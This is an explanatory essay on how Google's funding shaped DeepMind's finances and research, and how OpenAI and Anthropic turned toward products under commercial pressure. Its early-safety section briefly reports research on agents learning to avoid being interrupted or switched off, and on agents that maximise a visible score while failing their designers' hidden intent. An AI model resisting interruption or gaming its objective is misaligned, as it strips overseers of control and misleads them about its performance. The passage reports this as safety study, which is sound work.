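After interest and tax, DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Over the next three years it made profits of £44 million, £102 million and £61 million. The staff costs up to 2020 come from press reports on the accounts: Business Insider for 2017 and, by implication, 2016; Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* for 2018; and Analytics Drift for 2019 and 2020.

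All of the revenue in the table came from other companies in DeepMind's corporate group. A DeepMind spokeswoman told Business Insider that the 2017 figure mostly reflected work for Google, such as cooling its data centres and improving Google Assistant. DeepMind was making no money from its health projects at the time.

A firm that sells to the public earns more when customers want more of its product or will pay a higher price. DeepMind's fee depended on its own costs. Its 2022 accounts explain that it charged other Alphabet companies for research and development by adding a margin to the expenses it incurred:

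fee = expenses × (1 + margin)

In 2022 DeepMind's revenue was £1,080.7 million, about 7% more than its expenses of £1,009.6 million. The year before, the difference was about 9%. At the 2022 rate, if DeepMind had spent another £100 million on research for other Alphabet companies, its revenue would have risen by about £107 million, even if none of the results had reached a Google product.

DeepMind's revenue also followed its costs when they fell in 2022. Staff costs dropped by £375 million, partly because of lower charges for the shares that staff received as pay. Total expenses fell by £244 million and revenue by £284 million, or 21%. Revenue is a poor measure of Google's demand for DeepMind's research, since by that measure demand shrank by a fifth in the year ChatGPT came out.

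Corporate groups set up fees like this largely for tax reasons. If related companies could charge each other whatever they liked, they could move their profits to low-tax countries, so tax authorities expect prices close to those that unrelated companies would agree. DeepMind's auditors reviewed its transfer pricing policy, which governs these charges, to check that the company had calculated them properly. The review did not assess whether the research was useful to anyone.

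DeepMind's revenue rose from £266 million to £826 million in 2020, bringing its first profit. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentioned suggestions of creative accounting and noted that the company gave no specific reason for the increase. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) argued that if DeepMind had really become profitable, it had done so by tying itself to Google's products.

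A simpler explanation for the profit is a change in the contract between the companies. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that it transferred its intellectual property to another company in the group that October. A company that keeps the rights to its inventions can reasonably bear some of the cost of making them. One that works for somebody else will want all its costs back plus a profit, which is roughly what DeepMind received from 2020. The accounts do not state that the transfer caused the change, but the dates fit. TechTalks was probably right that the lab had become more closely tied to Google, though the transfer is better evidence of this than the profit.

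Some of the fee did pay for work that Google used in its products, but DeepMind does not break down its revenue, so outsiders cannot separate that part from the research Google was willing to fund for its own sake. The total is a reasonable guide to how much Alphabet would spend on the lab, but not to what anyone outside Alphabet would have paid.

### Debt, and what $5 billion would have bought

When DeepMind's fees covered less than half of its costs, it borrowed the rest. At the end of 2018 it had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year. It owed £883 million of this to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019 Google Ireland Holdings, another company in the group, waived about £1.1 billion of loans and interest.

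Accounting rules treat such a waiver as new capital from the owner rather than income, so it does not appear in the table and did not reduce that year's loss. It did remove a debt that DeepMind had no prospect of repaying from its own earnings, but the lab still depended on its parent's goodwill. When the directors signed the 2022 accounts, they relied on Google's written assurance of support for at least the next twelve months. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries, and Google in fact paid for much longer. But twelve months is very short by the standards of Manso's theory, in which a funder encourages risky research by binding itself in advance.

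DeepMind's accounts show expenses of £3.3 billion from 2018 to 2021, or about $4.3 billion at $1.30 to the pound. If it had left Google at the start of 2018 with the $5 billion its founders hoped to raise and no other income, and had spent as much as it did, it would have run out of money around the middle of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

An independent DeepMind might have grown more slowly or sold some services to Google. It might also have paid more for computing, since nobody outside the group knows how Google priced the chips DeepMind used. This rough estimate suggests the plan would have given the lab about four or five years before it had to persuade investors again, probably when its rivals had something to sell.

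### The end of the talks

The founders' position weakened as the talks dragged on. Once another Alphabet company owned the intellectual property, a departing DeepMind would have had to buy or license its own earlier work. In December 2019 Suleyman announced that he was leaving for a policy job at Google. The same month, Page stopped running Alphabet day to day and Pichai took over.

In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over, the Wall Street Journal reported. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. On the nine-member board that Mallaby describes, Alphabet would have held only three seats. According to Mallaby, Pichai refused because AI was central to Google's products.

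This fits the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which an owner has more to gain from control as research gets closer to a product. The timing fits less well, because Alphabet's executives had already called AI too strategic in 2015, when DeepMind had earned nothing and was best known for software that played Atari games. Google was using machine learning in search and other products by then, and its executives may have expected the lab's work to matter eventually. If so, the founders' best chance to win independence was during the 2014 negotiations, when Facebook was also bidding and they could still refuse to sell.

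Google refused DeepMind independence but continued to fund it generously. The lab's expenses grew from £54 million in 2015 to £1,254 million in 2021, while the negotiations were failing. DeepMind still chose most of its own projects, but Google kept the right to direct its research. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, without needing any outsider's consent.

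## What DeepMind worked on under Google's funding, 2014–2022

For about eight years after the sale, Google funded DeepMind and let Hassabis pursue "more or less whatever he liked", according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's biography. He began with games and moved on to scientific problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins. During the same years, OpenAI overtook DeepMind in large language models.

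The table lists DeepMind's best-known projects by the date when it announced or published the result.

| Date | Project | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Deep Q-network | Games | Scored more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Games | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 |
| July 2016 | Data-centre cooling | Work for Google | Cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40% |
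| September 2016 | WaveNet | Speech | Produced much more natural artificial speech |
| June 2017 | Learning from human preferences, with OpenAI | Safety | Taught a simulated robot a backflip from human judgments |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero | Games | Mastered chess, shogi and Go without studying human games |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | Games | Ranked above 99.8% of active players of StarCraft II |
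| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Science | Predicted many protein structures about as accurately as experiments |
| December 2021 | Gopher | Language | Outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests |
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | Programming | Performed like a middling human in programming contests |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | Language | Beat Gopher with a quarter of its size |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | Language and safety | Answered questions and cited evidence |

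### AlphaGo and the other game players

DeepMind chose games because they give a program a clear score and unlimited practice. Its Atari system used the same design for every game. It learned by reinforcement from the score and the pixels on the screen, trying actions and repeating those that led to more points.

Go was much harder because a player typically has about 250 possible moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. DeepMind trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it predicted the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. An improved version of this network then played against itself, and DeepMind used positions from those games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

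During a match AlphaGo explored one continuation after another. At each step it followed the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the continuations the search has explored after that move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried. A promising move that the search has hardly tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks with each attempt until Q matters more.

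In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol the following March. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, and after three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

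No customer had asked for this work, but Google benefited from it. The Lee Sedol match attracted worldwide attention, and Google announced soon afterwards that AlphaGo had been running on its new AI chips. A firm might reasonably pay for such publicity, which also helps it hire researchers. But publicity alone doesn't seem to explain why Google funded three more years of work on StarCraft, a video game.

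### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2020 scientists had published about 170,000 structures but knew the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, because otherwise the protein might stop working. The program compares the protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species to find positions that tend to change together. It builds a table of estimates about every pair of amino acids, then repeatedly uses the sequences to improve the table and the table to reinterpret the sequences. Another part of the network converts the result into three-dimensional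 positions. The program then feeds its answer back in and repeats the process several times. *Book Review*, a blog post on Mallaby's biography, notes that the program used the transformer, a type of network that Google had recently developed.

Researchers test such programs every two years in a competition called CASP, on proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score is:

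GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins. Its accuracy score is based on the percentage of amino acids it places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment, and AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4. By the summer of 2022 it had predicted the structures of nearly all proteins known to science, and DeepMind made the technology freely available, according to Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023). Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

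AlphaFold is the best evidence that protection from commercial demand changed DeepMind's priorities. The lab started the project in 2016 and worked on it for four years before the decisive result. Google sold no drugs, and DeepMind gave the predictions away. A lab that had to justify its budget to customers could hardly have done the same.

DeepMind trained the final system in a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, very little computing by the standards of large language models. A well-funded university could have afforded that, and David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a system nearly as accurate in July 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its method. Universities mostly lacked a large team of engineers and scientists who could work together on one problem for years without having to publish along the way. Google paid for such a team at DeepMind, and this was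 a larger expense than the computing.

### Work for Google and for hospitals

DeepMind also did work that Google could use immediately. It trained a system on sensor readings from data centres to predict how changes to the cooling equipment would affect energy use. In 2018 Google let the system control some of the equipment directly, under human supervision.

DeepMind's WaveNet began as a research project and became a product. Earlier speech software mostly joined together recorded fragments of a voice. WaveNet generated the sound wave directly, producing thousands of samples for each second of audio and predicting each from the ones before. In listening tests it closed more than half the gap between Google's best existing system and human speech. But it took 50 seconds to produce one second of sound, which was too slow for a voice assistant. Over the next year DeepMind and Google made it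 1,000 times faster, and Google Assistant began using it in October 2017. DeepMind chose the original problem, but the work to speed up WaveNet met a commercial need. DeepMind also improved app recommendations in Google's Play Store, arrival times in Google Maps and battery use on Android phones.

The Streams app was closer to an ordinary product. It alerted doctors and nurses at the Royal Free hospital group in London when blood tests suggested a kidney injury, using a standard National Health Service formula and no AI. The Royal Free had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that the hospital group had broken data protection law. Google took over the Streams team from DeepMind and announced in 2021 that it would close the app. Suleyman had led the health work, which came more from his interest in practical social problems than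 from pressure to make sales.

DeepMind's accounts allow a rough guess at the cost of its work for Google. If its 2017 fees from other Alphabet companies at least covered that cost, the work took no more than about a sixth of DeepMind's spending. The same calculation gives a limit of 37% for 2019. It can't be used from 2020, when the fees covered research of every kind. The unpaid health projects were an additional cost. Before 2019, the lab appears to have spent most of its money on work that no Google product needed.

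### Early safety research

Legg had worried about dangerous AI since before he helped found DeepMind, and the lab hired researchers to work on the problem while its systems were still playing games. In 2016 one of these researchers, Laurent Orseau, worked with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford on how people might switch off a learning agent safely. An agent that loses points whenever someone interrupts it may learn to avoid interruption. They showed that some learning methods already ignore the effect of interruptions and that others can be modified to do so.

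The most influential project was a collaboration with OpenAI, which published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* with DeepMind in 2017. It tackled goals that are hard to express as a score, such as doing a graceful backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. The researchers trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the choices:

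probability of preferring clip A = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total scores that the reward model gives the two clips, and e is about 2.718. The probability is one half if the scores are equal, and it increases as clip A's score rises relative to clip B's. The robot then practised to earn a high score from the model while the person kept comparing new clips. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time. OpenAI later used much the same method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions.

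In 2017, DeepMind's safety researchers built eight simple test worlds. Each had a score that the agent could see and a hidden measure of whether it had behaved as its designers wanted. Two of the best learning agents of the time did well on the visible score but badly on the hidden measure.

Both labs were largely free of customers when they worked on human preferences, so the project is weak evidence about whether a commercial lab would have done it. Later counts of safety papers combine DeepMind's protected years with the years that followed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, published between January 2022 and July 2024, into nine approaches. It found none on making groups of AI agents safe, although DeepMind had published more general work on how agents interact.

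*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers January 2020 to March 2025. About 20% of the corporate papers on generative AI in its sample (255 of 1,272) were about safety and reliability, compared with 14% of the academic ones (438 of 3,140). Setting Meta aside, Google DeepMind's output of such papers fell the most. The period includes almost two years after the 2023 merger, so the fall may reflect the merged lab's priorities or a decision to publish less, more than events under the earlier arrangement.

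### Google Brain and OpenAI in the same years

Google Brain, founded in 2011, was also part of Google but worked much more closely with its product teams than DeepMind did. Its researchers helped rebuild Google Translate around neural networks in 2016. The next year, a group from Brain and other parts of Google published the transformer while looking for a better way to translate. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. In a transformer, each word draws information directly from every other word, with more weight given to the relevant ones. The computer can process all the words at once, which makes it practical to train very large models on many chips. Almost every leading language model since then has been a transformer.

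A team trying to improve a product developed the transformer, probably the decade's most important AI invention. DeepMind had more freedom but produced nothing as widely used. Tsao saw much the same pattern at Bell Labs, where practical problems led to fundamental discoveries. But Google Brain's researchers also had considerable freedom, and they published the transformer for anyone to use, so they weren't simply building what a product needed.

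OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. It was founded as a non-profit and didn't sell access to its models until June 2020, so it had no customers when it began pursuing language models. It also trained agents to play video games, and in 2019 its Dota 2 system beat the reigning world champions. DeepMind had similar freedom and interests but came to a different conclusion about language.

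Customers made a clearer difference in programming. OpenAI's Codex model, which completes code as a programmer types, became the basis of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, first released as a preview in June 2021. Eight months later, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which was built to solve programming contest problems. It wrote a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and submitted up to ten of the rest. It ranked around the middle of the field in contests with more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode arguably solved harder problems than Codex, but it was much too slow and expensive for everyday use, and DeepMind didn't turn it into a product.

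### Why DeepMind came late to large language models

DeepMind trained its first very large language model, Gopher, in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, more than a year and a half after GPT-3 came out.

It then made one of the most important discoveries in the field. The computation needed to train a transformer is roughly:

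C = 6 × N × D

DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. This took about 5 × 10²³ calculations. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ calculations. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla answered about 67% of questions correctly and Gopher 60%. DeepMind had trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best balance between parameters and data, and concluded that developers should increase both at the same rate. Most labs, including OpenAI, had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

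DeepMind started late even though it had the computing power, which it used for Go. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found that OpenAI had to catch up with the training computation used by DeepMind's AlphaGo systems. By later estimates, AlphaGo Zero used about as much training computation in 2017 as GPT-3 did in 2020.

The founders' ideas about intelligence are a more likely cause. Hassabis was a neuroscientist, and he and his colleagues expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn by acting in a world, as animals do. As late as 2021, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and three co-authors argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward could account for all the abilities of intelligence, including language. Hassabis and his colleagues considered large language models crude by comparison. Mallaby, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong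 *Book review* of his biography, writes that they disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer believes that DeepMind underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and so fell behind for a while. Hassabis more or less conceded this in February 2023, when he told Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, that his "research soul" was a bit disappointed that language AI had needed only more computing power and data, but that this produced the best results.

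Those ideas could prevail because nobody at Google insisted on a different plan. But commercial pressure might not have helped before 2020. Google's customers wanted better translation, speech and search, and few people outside research knew what a large language model was. A more commercial DeepMind would probably have produced more systems like WaveNet, and perhaps no AlphaFold. After June 2020 OpenAI had paying customers, and from 2021 Copilot had users. A lab with its own products would have been more likely to notice these signs of demand. Freedom from commercial pressure probably hurt DeepMind more in those last two years than in the previous six.

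Google's internal divisions did not help either. Its research division trained a giant model, PaLM, and published it only a few days after DeepMind's Chinchilla. OpenAI, with far fewer staff, had concentrated on one model. According to Demis Hassabis in an unofficial transcript (Versolexis, *Demis Hassabis*), Google later pooled its resources to build the biggest models "rather than having two or three versions around the company".

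### Why Sparrow stayed in the laboratory

Sparrow was a chatbot that DeepMind built on Chinchilla and described in September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DeepMind trained it on people's ratings of its answers. It also gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not making threats or pretending to be human, and paid people to try to make it break them, which they did in 8% of conversations. Sparrow could search Google to answer factual questions and quote what it found, and its answers to these questions were plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

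DeepMind had the main ingredients of ChatGPT, but in January 2023 Hassabis said only that its chatbot Sparrow might enter a private test later that year, according to The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* (2023). DeepMind wanted more time to work on features such as citing sources. It never released Sparrow to the public, and after the merger Google concentrated on other chatbots.

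Hassabis's caution predated ChatGPT's success, so it was not just a later excuse. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls that Hassabis warned him against "moving fast and breaking things" in November 2022, a few weeks before the launch. DeepMind's ethics board had also debated whether to publish Chinchilla, since other firms could use it to build stronger models with fewer safeguards. Hassabis told Time that DeepMind published it partly because others already knew of the finding.

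Even so, Google's caution probably mattered more than Hassabis's, because Google also held back chatbots that DeepMind had nothing to do with. According to The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*, Google had a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in 2021, but turned neither into a product, and said this was mainly for safety reasons. Two engineers behind the chatbots left in 2021, reportedly frustrated that Google would not release them, and founded a chatbot company. Releasing a chatbot could also have hurt Google's business, since most of its income came from advertisements beside search results. A chatbot could leave less room for those advertisements if it worked well, or damage people's trust in Google if it invented facts.

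Once ChatGPT threatened that business, Google became more willing to take risks within weeks. The New York Times, quoted in *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, described an internal plan to review new AI technology faster and tolerate more risk. DeepMind's researchers didn't have to please customers, but Google had customers to protect, and it controlled what reached the public. On this reading, commercial demand was part of the reason Sparrow stayed in the laboratory, even though DeepMind was supposed to be insulated from it.

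### What publication counts can tell us

Counting papers is one way to check whether DeepMind's research was really broader than that of other corporate labs. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed 1.84 million preprints, papers that researchers share before formal publication, and picked out those on AI. They used a statistical model to find the topics in each paper's summary, then measured how diverse each group's research was in three ways. One of these measures, Rao-Stirling diversity, is:

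diversity = sum of (pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ) over all pairs of different topics

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the topics. If a lab works only on games and proteins, which are 0.8 apart, and divides its papers evenly between them, its diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, where the 2 counts the pair in both orders. If 90% of the papers are about games, its diversity falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.144.

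AI research as a whole became more diverse from 2012 until around 2017. In repeated random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on all three measures of diversity. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, online recommendations and the hardware for deep learning, and did less on health and on the ethical and legal effects of AI. Their papers received about twice as many citations on average as the rest.

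The result is weaker when Klinger and colleagues compare individual organisations. They studied 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, and controlled for how much each published. On the two measures that account for how evenly research is spread, all twelve estimates suggested that companies were narrower, but nine were less than twice their standard error, too uncertain to rely on. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which don't have customers in the usual sense. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) likewise found that universities had explored a wider variety of topics and that company papers had more citations.

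Klinger and colleagues count DeepMind separately from Google, and it was one of the five companies with the most AI papers, but they don't discuss the diversity of its research. They found that reinforcement learning, DeepMind's speciality, was one of the topics on which companies concentrated, so the lab's free choice of topic may have made corporate research look narrower. But DeepMind also did medical work of the sort that companies tended to neglect, including a system that recommended how urgently patients with eye disease needed treatment. The data end in August 2020, before AlphaFold 2, and the study doesn't show what caused the differences it describes.

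Cottier and colleagues analyzed 66,175 AI publications from 2010 to mid-2023, treating DeepMind separately from Google because of its historically "significant operational independence". They counted citations for three years after the year of publication. The average DeepMind paper had 91 citations, compared with 43 for the rest of Google and 125 for OpenAI. DeepMind had 755 papers, while Google had about 10,000. The database may have missed roughly a third of DeepMind's output, since a search for its name in authors' affiliations found 1,182 works and the official labels found 801.

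A count of which companies invented the techniques in the ten largest publicly documented language models put Google's labs other than DeepMind first by a wide margin. The models used OpenAI's inventions about a third as often, and Meta and DeepMind came next. This fits the story of Google Brain and the transformer, but the count covers only what was useful for language models. DeepMind's total therefore includes Chinchilla but not AlphaZero or AlphaFold 2. DeepMind would probably come first in a similar ranking for protein science.

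## OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's research lab turn to products, 2013–2026

Google could fund DeepMind without needing it to sell products to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had no parent company, and both were selling access to their models within five years of starting. Facebook, now Meta, funded its research lab, FAIR, from a growing advertising business, but eventually put product teams ahead of the lab.

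### OpenAI's search for money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and other backers committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

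The donors gave far less than they had pledged. In a 2024 account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI put the non-profit's donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The need for money also grew faster than the founders had expected. According to its tax filing, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about 2% of DeepMind's total expenses that year. OpenAI says its founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk wanted majority ownership and to be chief executive, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. He has since sued the company and disputes much of this account.

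In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company that outsiders could invest in (OpenAI, 2019). It said it needed to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that.

The non-profit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This gave the board stronger decision rights than DeepMind's founders ever got from Google. The cap on investors' returns did less to reduce commercial pressure, because investors want profits as much as any others do until they have made 100 times their money.

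OpenAI had about 100 employees at the time and no commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". That July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. When it announced the deal, OpenAI acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its computing costs, but said that doing so would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred commercial partner.

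In June 2020, fifteen months after it had described itself as a lab without products, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an interface that let other companies' software send text to the model and receive its replies. OpenAI said that sales would help pay for its research, that most small firms could not run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. The last reason isn't commercial, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI charged for access, because a lab can also restrict access to a free service.

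### What changed once OpenAI had customers

Customers soon became part of the training process. In January 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, models trained with the human-preference method it had developed with DeepMind. Many of the requests used in training came from people trying out OpenAI's paid service. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made OpenAI's models much more useful, by a standard its customers had largely set.

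In 2019 OpenAI said it had made breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, robotics and language. By 2021 it had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the team, said OpenAI did so because progress was easier in fields with more data. A lab without customers might have made the same choice for that scientific reason, but language was also the only one of the three areas bringing in much money.

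OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview to learn from user feedback, and introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest billions more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion.

In November 2023 the non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody disputed its legal power to dismiss him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of staff shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Staff had reasons besides money to support Altman, and the board explained itself badly. Even so, the board had much less power than its legal documents gave it, because nearly all the staff could leave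 for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

OpenAI then moved to remove its cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. The Japanese group SoftBank disclosed in 2025 that a planned $40 billion investment round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI first proposed ending the non-profit's control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring that October.

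| From | Legal form | Investors' returns | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Non-profit | None | The non-profit's board |
| March 2019 | Capped-profit company | Up to 100 times the investment in the first round | The non-profit's board |
| October 2025 | Public benefit corporation | No cap | The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors |

A public benefit corporation is an ordinary company in most respects, but its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI's shares and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI may sell shares to the public next, with a listing expected as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

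### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI made its most specific promise to protect research from commercial demand. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The wording matters because OpenAI's computing was growing quickly. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023. The team was then promised 20 units, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over its four years. If OpenAI later secured 400 units in total, those 20 would be only 5%. On another reading, the team was promised 20% of the growing total. OpenAI never published a figure, so outsiders could not check either version.

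Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to the promised 20% of computing power. Leike and Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups.

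In July 2024 OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to US senators that the company's promise to devote at least 20% of its computing to safety over several years had always covered safety work across the whole company. The announcement had presented the computing as a resource for the new team. A company-wide promise is easier to keep because OpenAI can decide which work counts. It could include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which any company selling a chatbot would have to do.

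The resignations are less clear evidence than the refused requests for computing. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, which would have made it hard for him to stay whatever happened to his team. He then started Safe Superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, that August. Schulman wanted to concentrate on making AI follow human intentions, but he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to such work. His account is a fair reason to doubt that OpenAI neglected safety research in general, but it does not explain why the company failed to deliver computing that it had publicly promised to one team.

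### Why Anthropic held back its first chatbot

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021 to make advanced AI safer. Its 2021 incorporation papers, quoted by Willison (2026), state that its purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement. Anthropic was therefore meant to build AI as well as study it, and it did not have to change its legal form when it started selling products.

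Anthropic's early money came from a few wealthy backers. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. This money let Anthropic operate for almost a year without selling anything. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so Anthropic could expect no more money from its largest backer.

By then Anthropic had a chatbot that the public could not use. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what such a model could do. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei told *Time* in 2024 that he suspected the delay was the right decision, though not a clear-cut one.

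OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after Anthropic had decided to delay releasing Claude, and this started the competition that Anthropic had hoped not to start. Anthropic released Claude to businesses in March 2023, after a delay of about a year. By waiting, it probably lost a chance to become the best-known chatbot company, and the delay seems unlikely to have slowed the field by more than a few months. But Anthropic had only committed to not pushing the frontier forward, and that reason for waiting disappeared once a competitor had done so.

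The need for money would probably have ended the delay anyway. Anthropic argued in the same document that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so its researchers had to work with such models, which are expensive. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion from investors over two years. It planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months. Anthropic's approach to safety research therefore required more money than donors or a single rich backer were likely to provide.

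### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus, a document American companies must file before they sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion. Customers mostly pay according to how much they use the models, and Anthropic expects this to continue.

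NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported Anthropic's warning that its income depends on usage while many of its computing costs are fixed. If growth slowed, the company might run short of cash or default on its loans. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers have no long-term contract and "are able to reduce or ... cease spending at any time", according to a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

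Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments vary with what they include. The Los Angeles Times puts them at roughly $500 billion. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus, gives more than $800 billion for data centres and computing infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate of around $450 billion for cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years. Anthropic cannot cancel most of these agreements.

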